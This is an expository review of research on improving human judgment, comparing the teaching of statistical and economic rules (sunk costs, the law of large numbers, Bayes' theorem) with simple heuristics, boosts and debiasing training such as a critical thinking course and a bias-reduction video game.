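# Teaching rational rules or simple heuristics: two ways to improve human decisions

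## What the two approaches are and where they came from

People often judge and choose in ways that conflict with logic, probability theory or economics. They keep funding projects that have already failed, and they read a positive medical test as near-certain proof of disease. Psychologists have two main remedies. One, normative training, teaches people the principles they are breaking so that they can apply them on their own. The other gives people a simple rule or decision aid that suits the task, with little theory.

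Suppose Sam has spent 200 dollars on programme A and cannot get the money back. From now on, switching to programme B would return 100 dollars more than staying with A, but Sam wants to stay because leaving feels like throwing away the 200 dollars. Economists call the 200 dollars a sunk cost and regard Sam's reluctance to switch as a mistake.

An economics teacher would explain that nothing Sam does today can bring back the 200 dollars, so the money counts equally against both programmes and drops out of the comparison. Only future costs and returns matter, and on those B is 100 dollars ahead. A coach with less time might give Sam a card that says to cross out everything already paid, then take the programme with the larger return from today. Sam ends up with B either way. The card takes a minute to learn, but it won't help Sam decide whether to leave a dull film. The teacher's principle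 applies to that decision and to whether to abandon a failing research project, provided Sam notices that these are sunk-cost problems too. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) point out in *A User's Guide to Debiasing* that people who hope to correct themselves must know the rule, notice when it applies and care enough to act on it.

A person who has learned a simple rule applies it from memory. A decision aid, such as Sam's card or a tree of yes-or-no questions, stays in view while the person decides. An incentive, such as a bonus from Sam's employer for making the better choice, raises the stakes without adding knowledge or tools. A nudge changes how the options are presented without forbidding any of them or changing prices much. For example, Sam's renewal form might arrive with B already ticked.

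Normative training and simple rules overlap. Both can be taught in a classroom, and leading advocates of simple rules count some statistical training among their own methods. It is therefore more useful to distinguish them by whether people learn general principles or procedures that fit a particular task. Even this distinction can be unclear. For example, many people believe that savings grow in a straight line, when at a constant rate of interest they grow exponentially. One can teach them compound interest or the rule of 72, by which money growing at x per cent a year doubles in about 72/x years. At 6 per cent the rule gives 12 years, and the exact figure is 11.9. Soll and colleagues mention the rule alongside lessons on compound interest, while Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, list it among the simple rules.

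### The standards and the errors

A normative model is a standard of correct reasoning or choice. For choices the usual standard is expected utility theory, in which utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome:

$$EU(a)=\sum_i P(o_i\mid a)\,u(o_i)$$

To maximize expected utility, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total.

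Let *w* be the wealth Sam has left after paying the 200 dollars, and *r* the future return on A. If both returns are certain, every probability is 1, and Sam only has to compare *u(w + r)* for A with *u(w + r + 100)* for B. Sam has already spent the 200 dollars in both cases, so anyone who prefers more money to less picks B.

For beliefs the standard is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* in the light of some data *D*:

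$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)+P(D\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

Of all the cases in which *D* turns up, take the share in which *H* is true.

Herzog and Hertwig give the example of a clinic where 10 per cent of last year's walk-in patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the patients with sepsis, 80 per cent have fever, chills and skin lesions, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. Under Bayes' theorem, the probability that a new patient with these symptoms has sepsis is the share of patients with both sepsis and the symptoms (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) divided by the share with the symptoms (0.08 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17), or about 47 per cent. Soll and colleagues use odds instead, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Prior odds of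 1 to 9 and a ratio of 8 give odds of 8 to 9, which is again about 47 per cent. A doctor who looks only at the 80 per cent will badly overestimate the probability, because most patients do not have sepsis and some of those have the symptoms anyway.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgments or choices from a normative model. Guesses that scatter evenly around the right answer contain error but no bias. Soll and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather have 25 dollars in 51 weeks than 20 dollars in 50 weeks, yet prefers 20 dollars today to 25 dollars in a week. The extra wait is one week in both cases, so the switch violates the normative model of discounting. Their definition excludes much unwise behaviour, such as planning to eat badly and then doing so. But someone who keeps planning to eat well and keeps giving in to snacks is a candidate for debiasing,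 the general name for attempts to reduce biases. Psychologists still disagree about which normative model should be the standard.

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. For example, a traveller might pick a restaurant by the length of the queue, without reading the menu or the prices. Sam's card is an unusually safe example, because the information it leaves out is irrelevant under expected utility theory too. Most heuristics leave out something relevant, and much of the dispute is about how often that does any harm.

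### One idea, two traditions

Both sides of the dispute trace their ideas to Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s. Simon held that people lack the knowledge, time and computing power to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. He also insisted that how well they decide depends on how well their methods fit the environment. According to *Nudge Versus Boost* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, 2015), some later researchers took up the first idea by trying to map the errors that come with human limits, and others took up the second by studying the fit between methods and environment.

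In the 1960s, before either project began, psychologists who studied judgment thought people were fairly good at it. They typically had people repeat a task many times, with feedback, and compared the results with statistical theory. Peterson and Beach reviewed this research in 1967 and found that the normative model gave "a good first approximation" to how people draw inferences. Psychologists at the time often described man as an intuitive statistician.

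Two Israeli psychologists, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, challenged that view. They and their followers mostly used short written problems, and found that people's answers repeatedly erred in the same direction. For instance, people estimating a quantity drift towards whatever number they have just seen, even one that came up at random. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, explained these errors mainly by heuristics. In an article a year later, they called these rules "highly economical and usually effective", but the cause of "systematic and predictable errors". Their work gave rise to the research tradition known as the heuristics-and-biases programme.

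Its founders took an early interest in correcting errors of judgment. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report sponsored by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, argued that such errors are often systematic and that people need procedures to correct them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, which is the feeling after an event that one could have seen it coming. The methods ranged from warning people about a bias, through telling them which way it pushes and giving them feedback, to extended training with coaching. Fischhoff compared this work to destructive testing in engineering, where one loads a design until it fails in order to learn when to trust it. In debiasing studies the bias is put under load, and judgment improves if the bias fails, but his review was pessimistic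 about how often that happened.

Fischhoff also distinguished between blaming a bias on the person and blaming it on the task, a distinction that Soll and colleagues still build on. Those who blame the person offer training and tools, while those who blame the task redesign it. Normative training, heuristics and the decision aids that people learn to use are all aimed at the person. Nudges redesign the task, and pessimism about training helped to make them attractive. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2019), in *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions*, explain why the designers of nudges rarely try to strengthen deliberate thinking. Many of them think biases are too robust to train away, since even experts in medicine and business succumb, and a default option that reaches a whole workforce is cheap. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the case for nudges in their book *Nudge* (2008), which gave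 the method its name and standard definition.

Other psychologists doubted that the errors were as deep as this implied. Phillips complained in 1983 that the experimenters almost never gave people feedback or invited them to resolve their own inconsistencies, and he called the result "a psychology of first impressions". If he was right, the experiments could not show how well people would do with practice. In *Prejudices about Bias*, Fischhoff (1985) sorted the objections into types, including proposals for different standards of optimal judgment.

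In the 1990s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues turned objections of this sort into a research programme. They start from the premise that people who face uncertainty and time pressure inevitably rely on simple heuristics, and they ask which heuristics do well in which environments. They call the fit between a strategy and its environment ecological rationality, a term that now also names the tradition. They grant that a heuristic can fail when someone uses it in the wrong environment, but they reject the older assumption that using less information always makes a person less accurate. This claim has the largest consequences for training because, if it holds, a teacher may be able to replace a calculation with a simple rule without any loss of accuracy. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme judge decisions against normative models, whereas Gigerenzer's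 group often disputes those models, though it accepts Bayes' theorem where people can measure the risks.

### What counts as a boost

Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig introduced the word "boost" in 2015 for the policies associated with Gigerenzer's programme, to which Hertwig had contributed. They thought "educate", which other authors had proposed, was too narrow because improving people's skills also requires presenting information in ways that suit the mind. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) gave the definition now in general use, in which a boost is an intervention that improves a person's competence to decide and leaves the choice to that person. Its purpose must be transparent, and people can decline it.

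They add a practical test for telling boosts from nudges. An intervention was probably a nudge if behaviour goes back to what it was after the intervention is removed, and probably a boost if the change persists. Decision aids are hard to classify this way, since Sam might well return to old habits after losing the card. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff account for such cases by distinguishing short-term boosts, which help only in a specific context, from long-term boosts, which add a lasting skill.

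One of their long-term boosts is a course in Bayesian reasoning. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught people to turn probabilities into natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that keep the base rate visible. For the sepsis clinic, a learner imagines 100 patients and draws a tree. Ten patients have sepsis, and 8 of them show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 show the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis, or 47 per cent. This matches the formula's result but takes only whole numbers and one division.

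Not everyone would call that course a boost. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) distinguish boosting from education in logic, probability theory and expected utility, which they criticize for demanding too much mental effort in realistic problems. They describe boosting as conveying simple heuristics, through either teaching or decision aids. *Nudge Versus Boost* (2020), an economics paper with the same title as the 2015 article, instead models a boost as a policy that removes a bias permanently and at no cost. Under that definition, normative training would be the ideal boost if it worked perfectly. The label "boost" is therefore not a reliable indication of what a trial tested. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, for example, taught probability theory through a procedure that fits one kind of problem, and their results are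 evidence about both approaches.

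## Teaching statistical and economic rules

For most of Western history, teachers assumed that abstract studies improve thinking in general. Plato wanted the leading men of the state to learn arithmetic, medieval scholars added the syllogism, and the humanists added Latin and Greek. Psychologists turned against the idea around 1900. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes how the psychologist Edward Thorndike trained people on tasks such as estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that they improved little on rectangles of another size and shape. He concluded that training the mind means developing "thousands of particular independent capacities". If Thorndike was right, teaching statistical and economic rules would do little to improve decisions in general, and a student who learned about sunk costs from business examples would still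 sit through a dull film because the ticket was already paid for.

In the 1980s the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues revived the older idea in a narrower form. They argued that people pick up rough versions of some abstract rules from experience, and that instruction can sharpen them. For example, almost everyone has some sense that ten visits to a restaurant are a better guide than one. Nisbett and his colleagues called this view formalist. On the rival view, rules stay tied to the domain in which people learned them, so learning to reason well about dice would not improve someone's reasoning about other subjects.

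The best-known evidence for the rival view came from logic problems. Peter Wason asked people to imagine cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and showed them an A, a B, a 4 and a 7. He asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with an A has a 4 on its back. Few people give the right answer, the A and the 7 (an A behind the 7 would break the rule). Yet people had no trouble when other researchers asked them to check whether every sealed envelope had a 50-lire stamp, a problem with the same logical form.

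Statistical reasoning is just as uneven. Nisbett's group had found that most answers to a problem about a lottery mention a statistical idea such as chance or sample size. About half do so when the problem concerns sport or grades, and only a quarter when it concerns a personal judgment, such as which college course to take. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) considered two explanations. People may have one rule and often fail to see that it applies, or they may have separate rules for separate subjects, some better than others. Training people might show which explanation is right, which observing untrained people cannot do. If there is one rule, a lesson about coloured balls in an urn should help people choose a college, and worked examples about sport should help them as much with problems about slot machines as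 with problems about athletes.

### Twenty-five minutes on the law of large numbers

Fong and colleagues recruited 347 people from the New Jersey suburbs for their first experiment. About a third were high school students, and most of the rest were women without full-time jobs. The lesson was the law of large numbers: the larger a random sample is, the more closely its make-up is likely to match that of the whole population.

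The experimenters assigned small groups at random to five conditions. People in the rule condition read four pages on sampling and then watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn that was 70 per cent blue and 30 per cent red, in samples of 1, 4 and 25. For a sample of *n* gumballs, the standard deviation of the blue share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{n}}$$

which comes to 46 percentage points for one gumball, 23 for four and 9 for 25.

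People in the examples condition read three worked problems instead of seeing the urn. In one, a law firm hires two graduates of less prestigious schools, both do very well, and a partner concludes that such graduates are as good as any. The model answer treats the two lawyers as a sample of two. Even if only 40 per cent of such graduates were excellent, there would be a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both hires were, so two out of two would not be very surprising.

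A third condition combined the rule and the examples and took about 25 minutes. In the "demand" condition, people read only a one-sentence definition of the law with a brief illustration, so the experimenters could see whether a hint was enough. The control groups had no training.

Everyone then had 80 minutes to write answers to 18 everyday problems. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. A coder who did not know each person's training counted an answer as statistical if it brought in chance or sample size, and as good if it used the idea correctly. A good statistical answer is that Keith has seen a handful of plays while the old man has seen years of them. The answer that each man was lucky on a different machine is statistical but poor, and the answer that the old man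 may have been lying is not statistical.

The law of large numbers applies to 15 of the 18 problems. The last column of the table is the share of all answers that were both statistical and good, which is the product of the other two columns.

| Condition | Statistical answers | Good answers among these | Good statistical answers among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| Demand (hint only) | 44% | 58% | 25% |
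| Rule | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The hint had almost no effect, so a wish to please the experimenters does not explain the gains. Either kind of training helped, and the two together doubled the share of good statistical answers. Even so, minutes after the lesson, the best-trained groups gave no such answer to more than half of the problems. Fong and colleagues had also deliberately chosen problems that some untrained people answer statistically. They caution that brief training may not help with harder problems that almost nobody answers statistically, such as those in many well-known demonstrations of bias.

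A person who has just learned a rule about sample size may overapply it and complain that a sample is too small when it is large. Fong and colleagues called such complaints false alarms and looked for them in seven problems. In one, a tax auditor checks 4,000 returns picked at random and finds as many errors in the government's favour as in the taxpayers'. Her boss insists that a bigger sample would prove her wrong. In another, a brewery tests 300 cases of new bottles to see whether they jam its machinery, which mechanics have just overhauled. The foreman deserves criticism for the overhaul, not for the number of bottles.

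Training led people to overuse the rule, but not by much. People raised almost no false alarms on three of the seven problems, and on a fourth the rate was about 10 per cent with or without training. On the other three, the rate was about 16 per cent with training and 10 per cent without. On the auditor problem, people who had studied the worked examples raised fewer false alarms than those who had learned only the rule, probably because one example had shown them a sample that was large enough.

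However, that example is itself flawed. A student finds that 68 per cent of 110 baseball players improved after they married, and the model answer concludes that marriage improves a player's performance. The student has not compared them with players who stayed single, who may have improved just as much over the same years. A sample of 110 is large enough to estimate how many married players improve, but it cannot show why. The false-alarm count would not have included this misplaced trust in a large sample, because it covered only needless complaints about small ones.

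### Noticing that a rule applies

Fong and colleagues examined separately whether people noticed that a statistical rule applied and whether they applied it correctly, using equal numbers of problems about obviously random events, measurable things such as athletic results, and personal judgments. The type of problem mainly affected whether people saw a role for statistics at all. They gave statistical answers to 75 per cent of the problems about random events, 48 per cent of those about measurable things and 33 per cent of those about personal judgments. Of these statistical answers, 63, 53 and 55 per cent respectively were good, and the differences were not statistically significant.

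The evidence on the quality of answers is slightly weaker than it looks, because it covers only people who had already noticed the sampling problem. Those who notice one in a choice of college may be better at statistics than those who notice one in a lottery. If so, the figures could hide a difference between the two cases in how hard the rule is to apply.

Fong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only one detail of a story. In the story, a businesswoman who has an excellent meal at a new restaurant usually goes back, and the next meal is usually worse. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow extreme ones. Few restaurants serve only excellent meals, so an excellent first meal is probably due partly to luck. Only 5 per cent of students who had never taken a statistics course gave this kind of explanation. Most assumed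 that something had changed, such as the chef or the diner's expectations.

In the other version, the diner is a businessman in Japan who cannot read the menu and orders by dropping a pencil on it. Half of the untrained students now gave a statistical explanation, but the pencil did not make their explanations any better. Only about 10 per cent of their statistical answers were good, compared with almost 80 per cent among scientists at a research laboratory. The scientists no doubt differed from the students in more than their statistics courses, so this comparison is weak evidence about training. That weakness does not affect the finding that more untrained students gave statistical explanations when the diner used a pencil.

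Training increased noticing about as much for personal judgments as for lotteries. In another experiment, 166 undergraduates at the University of Michigan either learned the rule with examples of only one type or had no training. Untrained students gave statistical answers to 53 per cent of the problems, and the trained groups to between 72 and 81 per cent. Trained students did no better on the type of problem they had studied than on the others, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people apply a rule only in the domain where they learned it. But the gap between types of problem remained. Across all the groups, most of them trained, people gave statistical answers to 91 per cent of the problems about random events but only 56 per cent of those about personal judgments.

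Fong and colleagues warn against expecting such complete transfer everywhere. Their domains were very broad, and people took the test while the lesson was fresh. The test booklet also told trained people that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, a reminder nobody gives them outside a laboratory. A similar prompt had not helped people in the demand condition, but it may help people who have just learned what the law means.

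### Tests outside the lesson

In their last experiment, Fong and colleagues tested students without telling them. They picked 193 men at random from a large introductory statistics course at Michigan and telephoned half of them in the first week of term and the other half in the last week. The interviewer said she was running a survey of students' opinions on sport. After some genuine opinion questions, she asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A typical non-statistical answer was that he is resting on his laurels. A good statistical answer was that he won the award in an exceptional year and will probably be closer to average in the next.

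The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16 per cent in the first week to 37 per cent in the last. On a question about why nobody keeps up the very high batting averages of the first two weeks of a season, the share rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the answers improved in quality. None of the students voiced any suspicion. The course made no difference on two other questions, and Fong and colleagues say they cannot explain why. One of these questions asked students to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance, a subject close to that of Fong and colleagues' own faulty example.

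This is better evidence of transfer than the laboratory results, because the students had to see for themselves that statistics was relevant. It is weaker evidence that the course caused the rise, because Fong and colleagues did not interview students outside the course. Some of the rise could have come from other classes taken that term. Even at the end of the course, most students explained the rookie's decline without statistics.

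Lehman and colleagues studied longer training by giving a multiple-choice reasoning test to new graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at Michigan, and another version to many of the same students two years later. Some questions concerned samples and chance, and others the need for comparison groups. In one comparison question, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12 per cent fall in crime. The reply that most weakens his claim is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two most similar cities nearby.

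Psychology students improved greatly on these questions, and medical students improved substantially. Law and chemistry students showed no significant gain. All four groups made only small gains in verbal reasoning, so the psychology students had not simply become better at tests. The students had chosen their own fields, but those the researchers followed had started with similar scores on the statistical questions. Only 18 chemistry students remained after two years, which is a small sample for concluding that chemistry training has no effect.

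A comparison of first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a similar result for chemistry, but the results for psychology differed by branch. In the social-science branches, such as social and clinical psychology, third-year students answered 64 per cent of the statistical and methodological questions correctly, compared with 41 per cent for first-year students. In branches closer to natural science, such as physiological psychology, third-year students scored 36 per cent and first-year students 47 per cent. There were only 17 students in this group, so the difference could easily be chance. Both kinds of psychologist learn the rules formally, but Lehman and colleagues suspect that the social scientists gain more because their research makes them apply the rules to everyday events. If they are right, graduate school helps largely by giving students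 practice in noticing when the rules apply.

Formal logic is much harder to teach in this way. Lehman and colleagues report that neither an intensive session nor a whole course in logic helped people with problems like Wason's cards. A brief lesson on how obligations work did help, especially with problems that people could interpret in terms of obligations. Nisbett's explanation, in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, is that people already have some grasp of sampling and chance, which teaching can improve, whereas the less intuitive rules of logic are too artificial to build on anything they use. The formalist view is therefore much narrower than the old faith in Latin, since it holds that training transfers only for rules people already partly know.

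### Costs and benefits

Economic rules seem to belong in that category, since many people will agree, when asked in the right way, that there is no use throwing good money after bad. In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) randomly assigned people without economic training to receive a brief lesson in the cost-benefit rules for sunk costs and opportunity costs. An opportunity cost is what a person gives up by not taking the best alternative.

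According to Nisbett, the sessions lasted less than an hour. Two weeks later, callers posing as opinion pollsters asked the students questions that looked nothing like the ones in the lesson, and the trained students followed the rules more often than the untrained ones. Larrick and colleagues also found an effect on what people said they had done in their own lives, though such reports are weaker evidence than observed behavior. But the experiment is rare in combining random assignment, which makes it likely that the lesson caused the difference, with a disguised call made when the lesson was no longer fresh.

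Ordinary economics teaching looks less effective. Nisbett reports that students who had taken one economics course were no more likely than others to use cost-benefit rules for policy questions or personal choices. Economics professors used these rules much more than biology or humanities professors did, but people who already think this way may be more likely to become economists.

In *Does Learning Economics Make You Less Susceptible to the Sunk Cost Fallacy?*, Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer (2025) tested a 10- to 12-minute lesson that used pop songs to explain sunk costs. Their 256 students at the University of Texas at Austin answered eight questions at the start of the semester and again right after the lesson, which came about halfway through. The average score fell from 10.5 to 8.9, about 15 per cent, on a scale from 0 to 40 where higher scores mean more attention to sunk costs.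 The study had no untaught group, so some of this small change may reflect the rest of the course or students answering the same questions a second time.

The average fell by 1.0 point among the 94 students who were new to economics, which was not a significant change. It fell by 1.9 points among those who had studied economics before, but Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer did not test whether the two falls differed. They also could not tell how long the effect lasted, because too few students took the final survey.

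### A semester of prohibitions

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report much larger effects from a one-semester course in the philosophy department of an American state university. The course taught five rules, along with other material:

- Causal rule: do not infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Regression rule: do not credit a cause with a change that regression to the mean could explain.
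- Sunk cost rule: do not let sunk costs count in favour of an option.
- Opportunity cost rule: do not accept an option just because it brings a net gain, or reject it just because it brings a net loss, without looking at the alternatives.
- Gambler's fallacy rule: do not expect independent events, such as coin tosses, to even out.

All five rules are short prohibitions that require no calculation. Bishop and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, since earlier research suggests that training works better with simple rules than with something like Bayes' theorem. Any of them would fit on Sam's card, yet they apply to wars and love affairs as well as business programmes. The drawback is that a student can obey a prohibition and still not know the answer. A student who follows the causal rule will not conclude from a fall in crime that a new law worked, but will need another way to find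 out whether it did.

The teaching began with what Bishop and colleagues call the commitment phase, in which the teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that most students applied the rule unprompted. In the case for the causal rule, someone eats a chocolate bar, develops acne the next day and blames the chocolate. In the case for opportunity costs, someone who may choose one of three envelopes finds five dollars in the first and takes it without looking in the others. The students usually worked out and defended the rule themselves, and the teacher then invited them to commit to it. Each rule also had a catchphrase, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls".

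Students spent the rest of the semester in the recognition phase, working through many cases where the rule was harder to see. A student might notice that a claim about an exercise regime lacked a comparison group, but judge the death penalty by political conviction. The teacher would then ask whether this case wasn't like the earlier chocolate or envelope problems, and leave the student to resolve the inconsistency. The course mixed problems for different rules, so students could not tell from the week's topic which rule they needed. It thus devoted most of its effort to recognition, the step that had varied most in the experiments of Fong and colleagues.

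To test the course, Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 in three other introductory philosophy classes. At the start and end of the semester, each student read a set of facts and a conclusion for each rule, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the facts supported the conclusion. In one question, crime in Moldova had fallen by 3 per cent in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. Low ratings were correct. Sixteen months after the course, 94 of the students, 28 of them from the critical thinking classes, took another test with new questions.

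The effects in the table are in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large. The last two columns include only the 94 students who took all three tests, and show how many points lower the trained students rated the bad arguments than the untrained students did.

| Rule | Published effect, end of semester | Published effect, 16-month analysis | Gap in points, end of semester | Gap in points, 16 months |
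|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Regression | 1.42 | 0.96 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Sunk cost | 2.01 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Opportunity cost | 1.35 | 1.06 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

By the end of the semester, the course had made a large difference on four of the five rules. On sunk costs, the average rating among all the trained students fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the untrained students' average stayed at about 5.5. Most students already rejected the gambler's fallacy at the start, which left little room for improvement.

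The published effects for the 16-month analysis, 0.83 to 1.06 on the same four rules, come from a statistical test that covers all three sittings, so they include the improvement during the semester as well as what remained afterwards. The gaps in points are a better measure of retention. Most of the benefit remained for causes and opportunity costs, but the regression gap shrank by more than half, to about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The sunk-cost gap persisted fairly well, although the trained students in this smaller group were already 0.8 points ahead before the course began.

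The trained students' scores alone probably exaggerate how much they forgot. Their average rating on the causal question rose from 2.3 at the end of the semester to 3.4 at the last test, as if they had lost half of what they had gained. But the untrained students' ratings also rose, from 4.3 to 5.0, which suggests that the new question made the wrong answer more tempting. It described pollution that had stayed the same after new regulations and asked whether this showed that the regulations had no effect, so students had to recognize the causal rule in a case where nothing had changed.

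To check whether the course merely made students suspicious of every argument, Bishop and colleagues added two sound arguments to the test, one about causes and one about opportunity costs. The causal one adds to the Moldova example the fact that crime fell by only 1 per cent in similar countries without the law. At the end of the semester, the trained students rated both arguments about as highly as before. At 16 months, they were slightly harsher than the untrained students on the opportunity cost argument, which could reflect either excessive doubt or healthy caution. The test included no sound argument that mentioned past spending, such as one about a refundable deposit, so a student who had learned to dismiss all talk of money already paid would have done perfectly on sunk costs.

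The design has other weaknesses. Students chose their courses, and those who sign up for critical thinking may be readier to learn it. Both groups had similar scores at the start, so this alone is unlikely to explain such large improvements, but it could explain part of them. Each sitting had only one question for each rule, so the results depend heavily on how that question was worded. Only about a quarter of the students returned after 16 months. They may not have been typical, and an average over 28 people is imprecise even if they were. Bishop and colleagues did not preregister the study. Their earlier comparison of 147 trained and 248 untrained students had similar results up to 19 weeks after the course, which makes a fluke less likely.

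The trial also cannot show which part of the course mattered. Bishop and colleagues favour the idea that students who have publicly committed to a rule keep using it once they learn to recognize when it applies. But the students also had catchphrases, months of feedback and a grade to work for. A semester of such teaching is expensive, and nobody knows how much of it is necessary.

The most serious doubt is whether former students would notice that a rule applies without being prompted. The authors, one of whom had taught the trained classes, presented all three tests in the same format. A former student who gets a message from them, followed by a set of facts and a conclusion to judge, has a strong hint that one of the rules from the course applies. The students whom Fong and colleagues telephoned about baseball had no such hint, but they were still taking the statistics course or had barely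 finished it. A disguised call 16 months after a course would test both whether students remember the rules and whether they notice when one applies.

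## Short training against named biases

A course like that of Bishop and colleagues takes a semester. Other researchers have tried to improve decisions in about an hour, starting with errors instead of rules. The trainer names a bias, such as anchoring (when people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen), and shows people how to avoid it.

These sessions draw on the four methods that Fischhoff reviewed in 1982. Suppose Sam has to guess what a used car is worth after seeing an asking price of 9,000 dollars. The first method is to warn Sam that the asking price can distort the guess, without saying in which direction. The second is to add that guesses usually end up too close to the asking price, so Sam knows which way to correct but not how far. The third is to give feedback on a series of Sam's own guesses, which shows the size of the error. The fourth is coaching, which adds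 a remedy, such as starting again from a different figure, and enough practice for Sam to use it without a reminder.

### Why facts about biases do little

Many critical thinking textbooks only define the main biases and give a few examples. Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, call this the "intuitive approach". It assumes that students who know which biases exist and how they distort reasoning will be able to detect and reduce their own. Kenyon and Beaulac think this assumption is mostly false. Fischhoff had already reported that explaining hindsight bias to people and asking them to avoid it did little to reduce it, and later experiments on other biases had similar results.

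Part of the explanation is the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. Sam may know that people anchor, and even admit to doing it often, yet feel sure that today's guess is sound and so see no reason to correct it. People also easily believe that they have corrected a bias when they have not. A manager who stops to ask whether she is being fair may review the case with the same bias and become more confident in her judgment.

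According to Kenyon and Beaulac, the most effective remedy for bias is to consider other possible outcomes and what would have had to happen to bring them about. But it works mainly in experiments where somebody prompts people to do it. On their own, people may not think of it, or may fail to come up with plausible alternatives. Students easily learn and remember facts that do not reduce bias much, but it is hard to teach them to use the more effective technique as a habit. Kenyon and Beaulac are doubtful about the value of almost every skill that people must apply alone at the moment of judgment. They would also teach students to set up procedures and surroundings that limit the damage from bias.

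### A game against a video

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared training that included feedback and practice with training that did not. A US intelligence research agency funded the work and chose six biases it thought affected analysts. The researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. In the video, a narrator defined three biases and suggested remedies, and actors demonstrated the biases. In the game, players investigated a mystery and made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each of three levels, they found out how biased they had been, learned remedies and practised on new problems.

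The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by a person's character when the situation accounts for it). The second covered anchoring, social projection (assuming others think and feel as one does) and representativeness (judging probability by how typical something looks). About 240 people completed the laboratory session in each experiment, and four-fifths of them took another test online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks in the second.

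The table shows how much bias fell from its level before training, in standard deviations. These figures measure change within the same people, so they are not directly comparable with the differences between trained and untrained students in Bishop and colleagues' trial.

| Bias | Game, same day | Game, follow-up | Video, same day | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
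| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

At the follow-up, the game had the larger effect on four of the six biases, and the video did about as well on anchoring and representativeness. Yet the people who watched the video had learned more facts. In the first experiment, their score on a test of recognizing biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 on the day of training, while the players' score rose from 36 to 59. This fits Kenyon and Beaulac's claim that knowing about a bias is a poor guide to avoiding it. But the video gave no feedback, and most of its effects were still there two or three months later, which is more than one would expect from their argument.

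The comparison does not show that feedback caused the difference between the game and the video. The game lasted twice as long and also taught some rules of logic and statistics, such as that large samples are more reliable. The study also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests several times. This matters most for the evidence of transfer. The game taught people to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the test covered three more. After eight weeks, the players had improved by 0.24 standard deviations on the forms they had studied and by 0.65 on the others. It would be odd for training to work better on forms it did not cover, and practice with the test may be part of the explanation.

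Three members of the same team later added the missing untrained group. In *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) gave 277 people in Boston the pre- and post-training tests. The untrained group had only a five-minute break between the two. They improved by 0.38 standard deviations overall, compared with 1.52 for the video group and 2.00 for the game group, so practice at the tests explains little of the immediate gain. Another group watched someone else's game live on their own screens. They improved by 1.86, not significantly less than the players, although they got no feedback on their own errors. Seeing another person make a mistake and get corrected may be nearly as useful as being corrected oneself. The study tested people only on the day, so it could not show how much practice contributes to the figures at 8 and 12 weeks.

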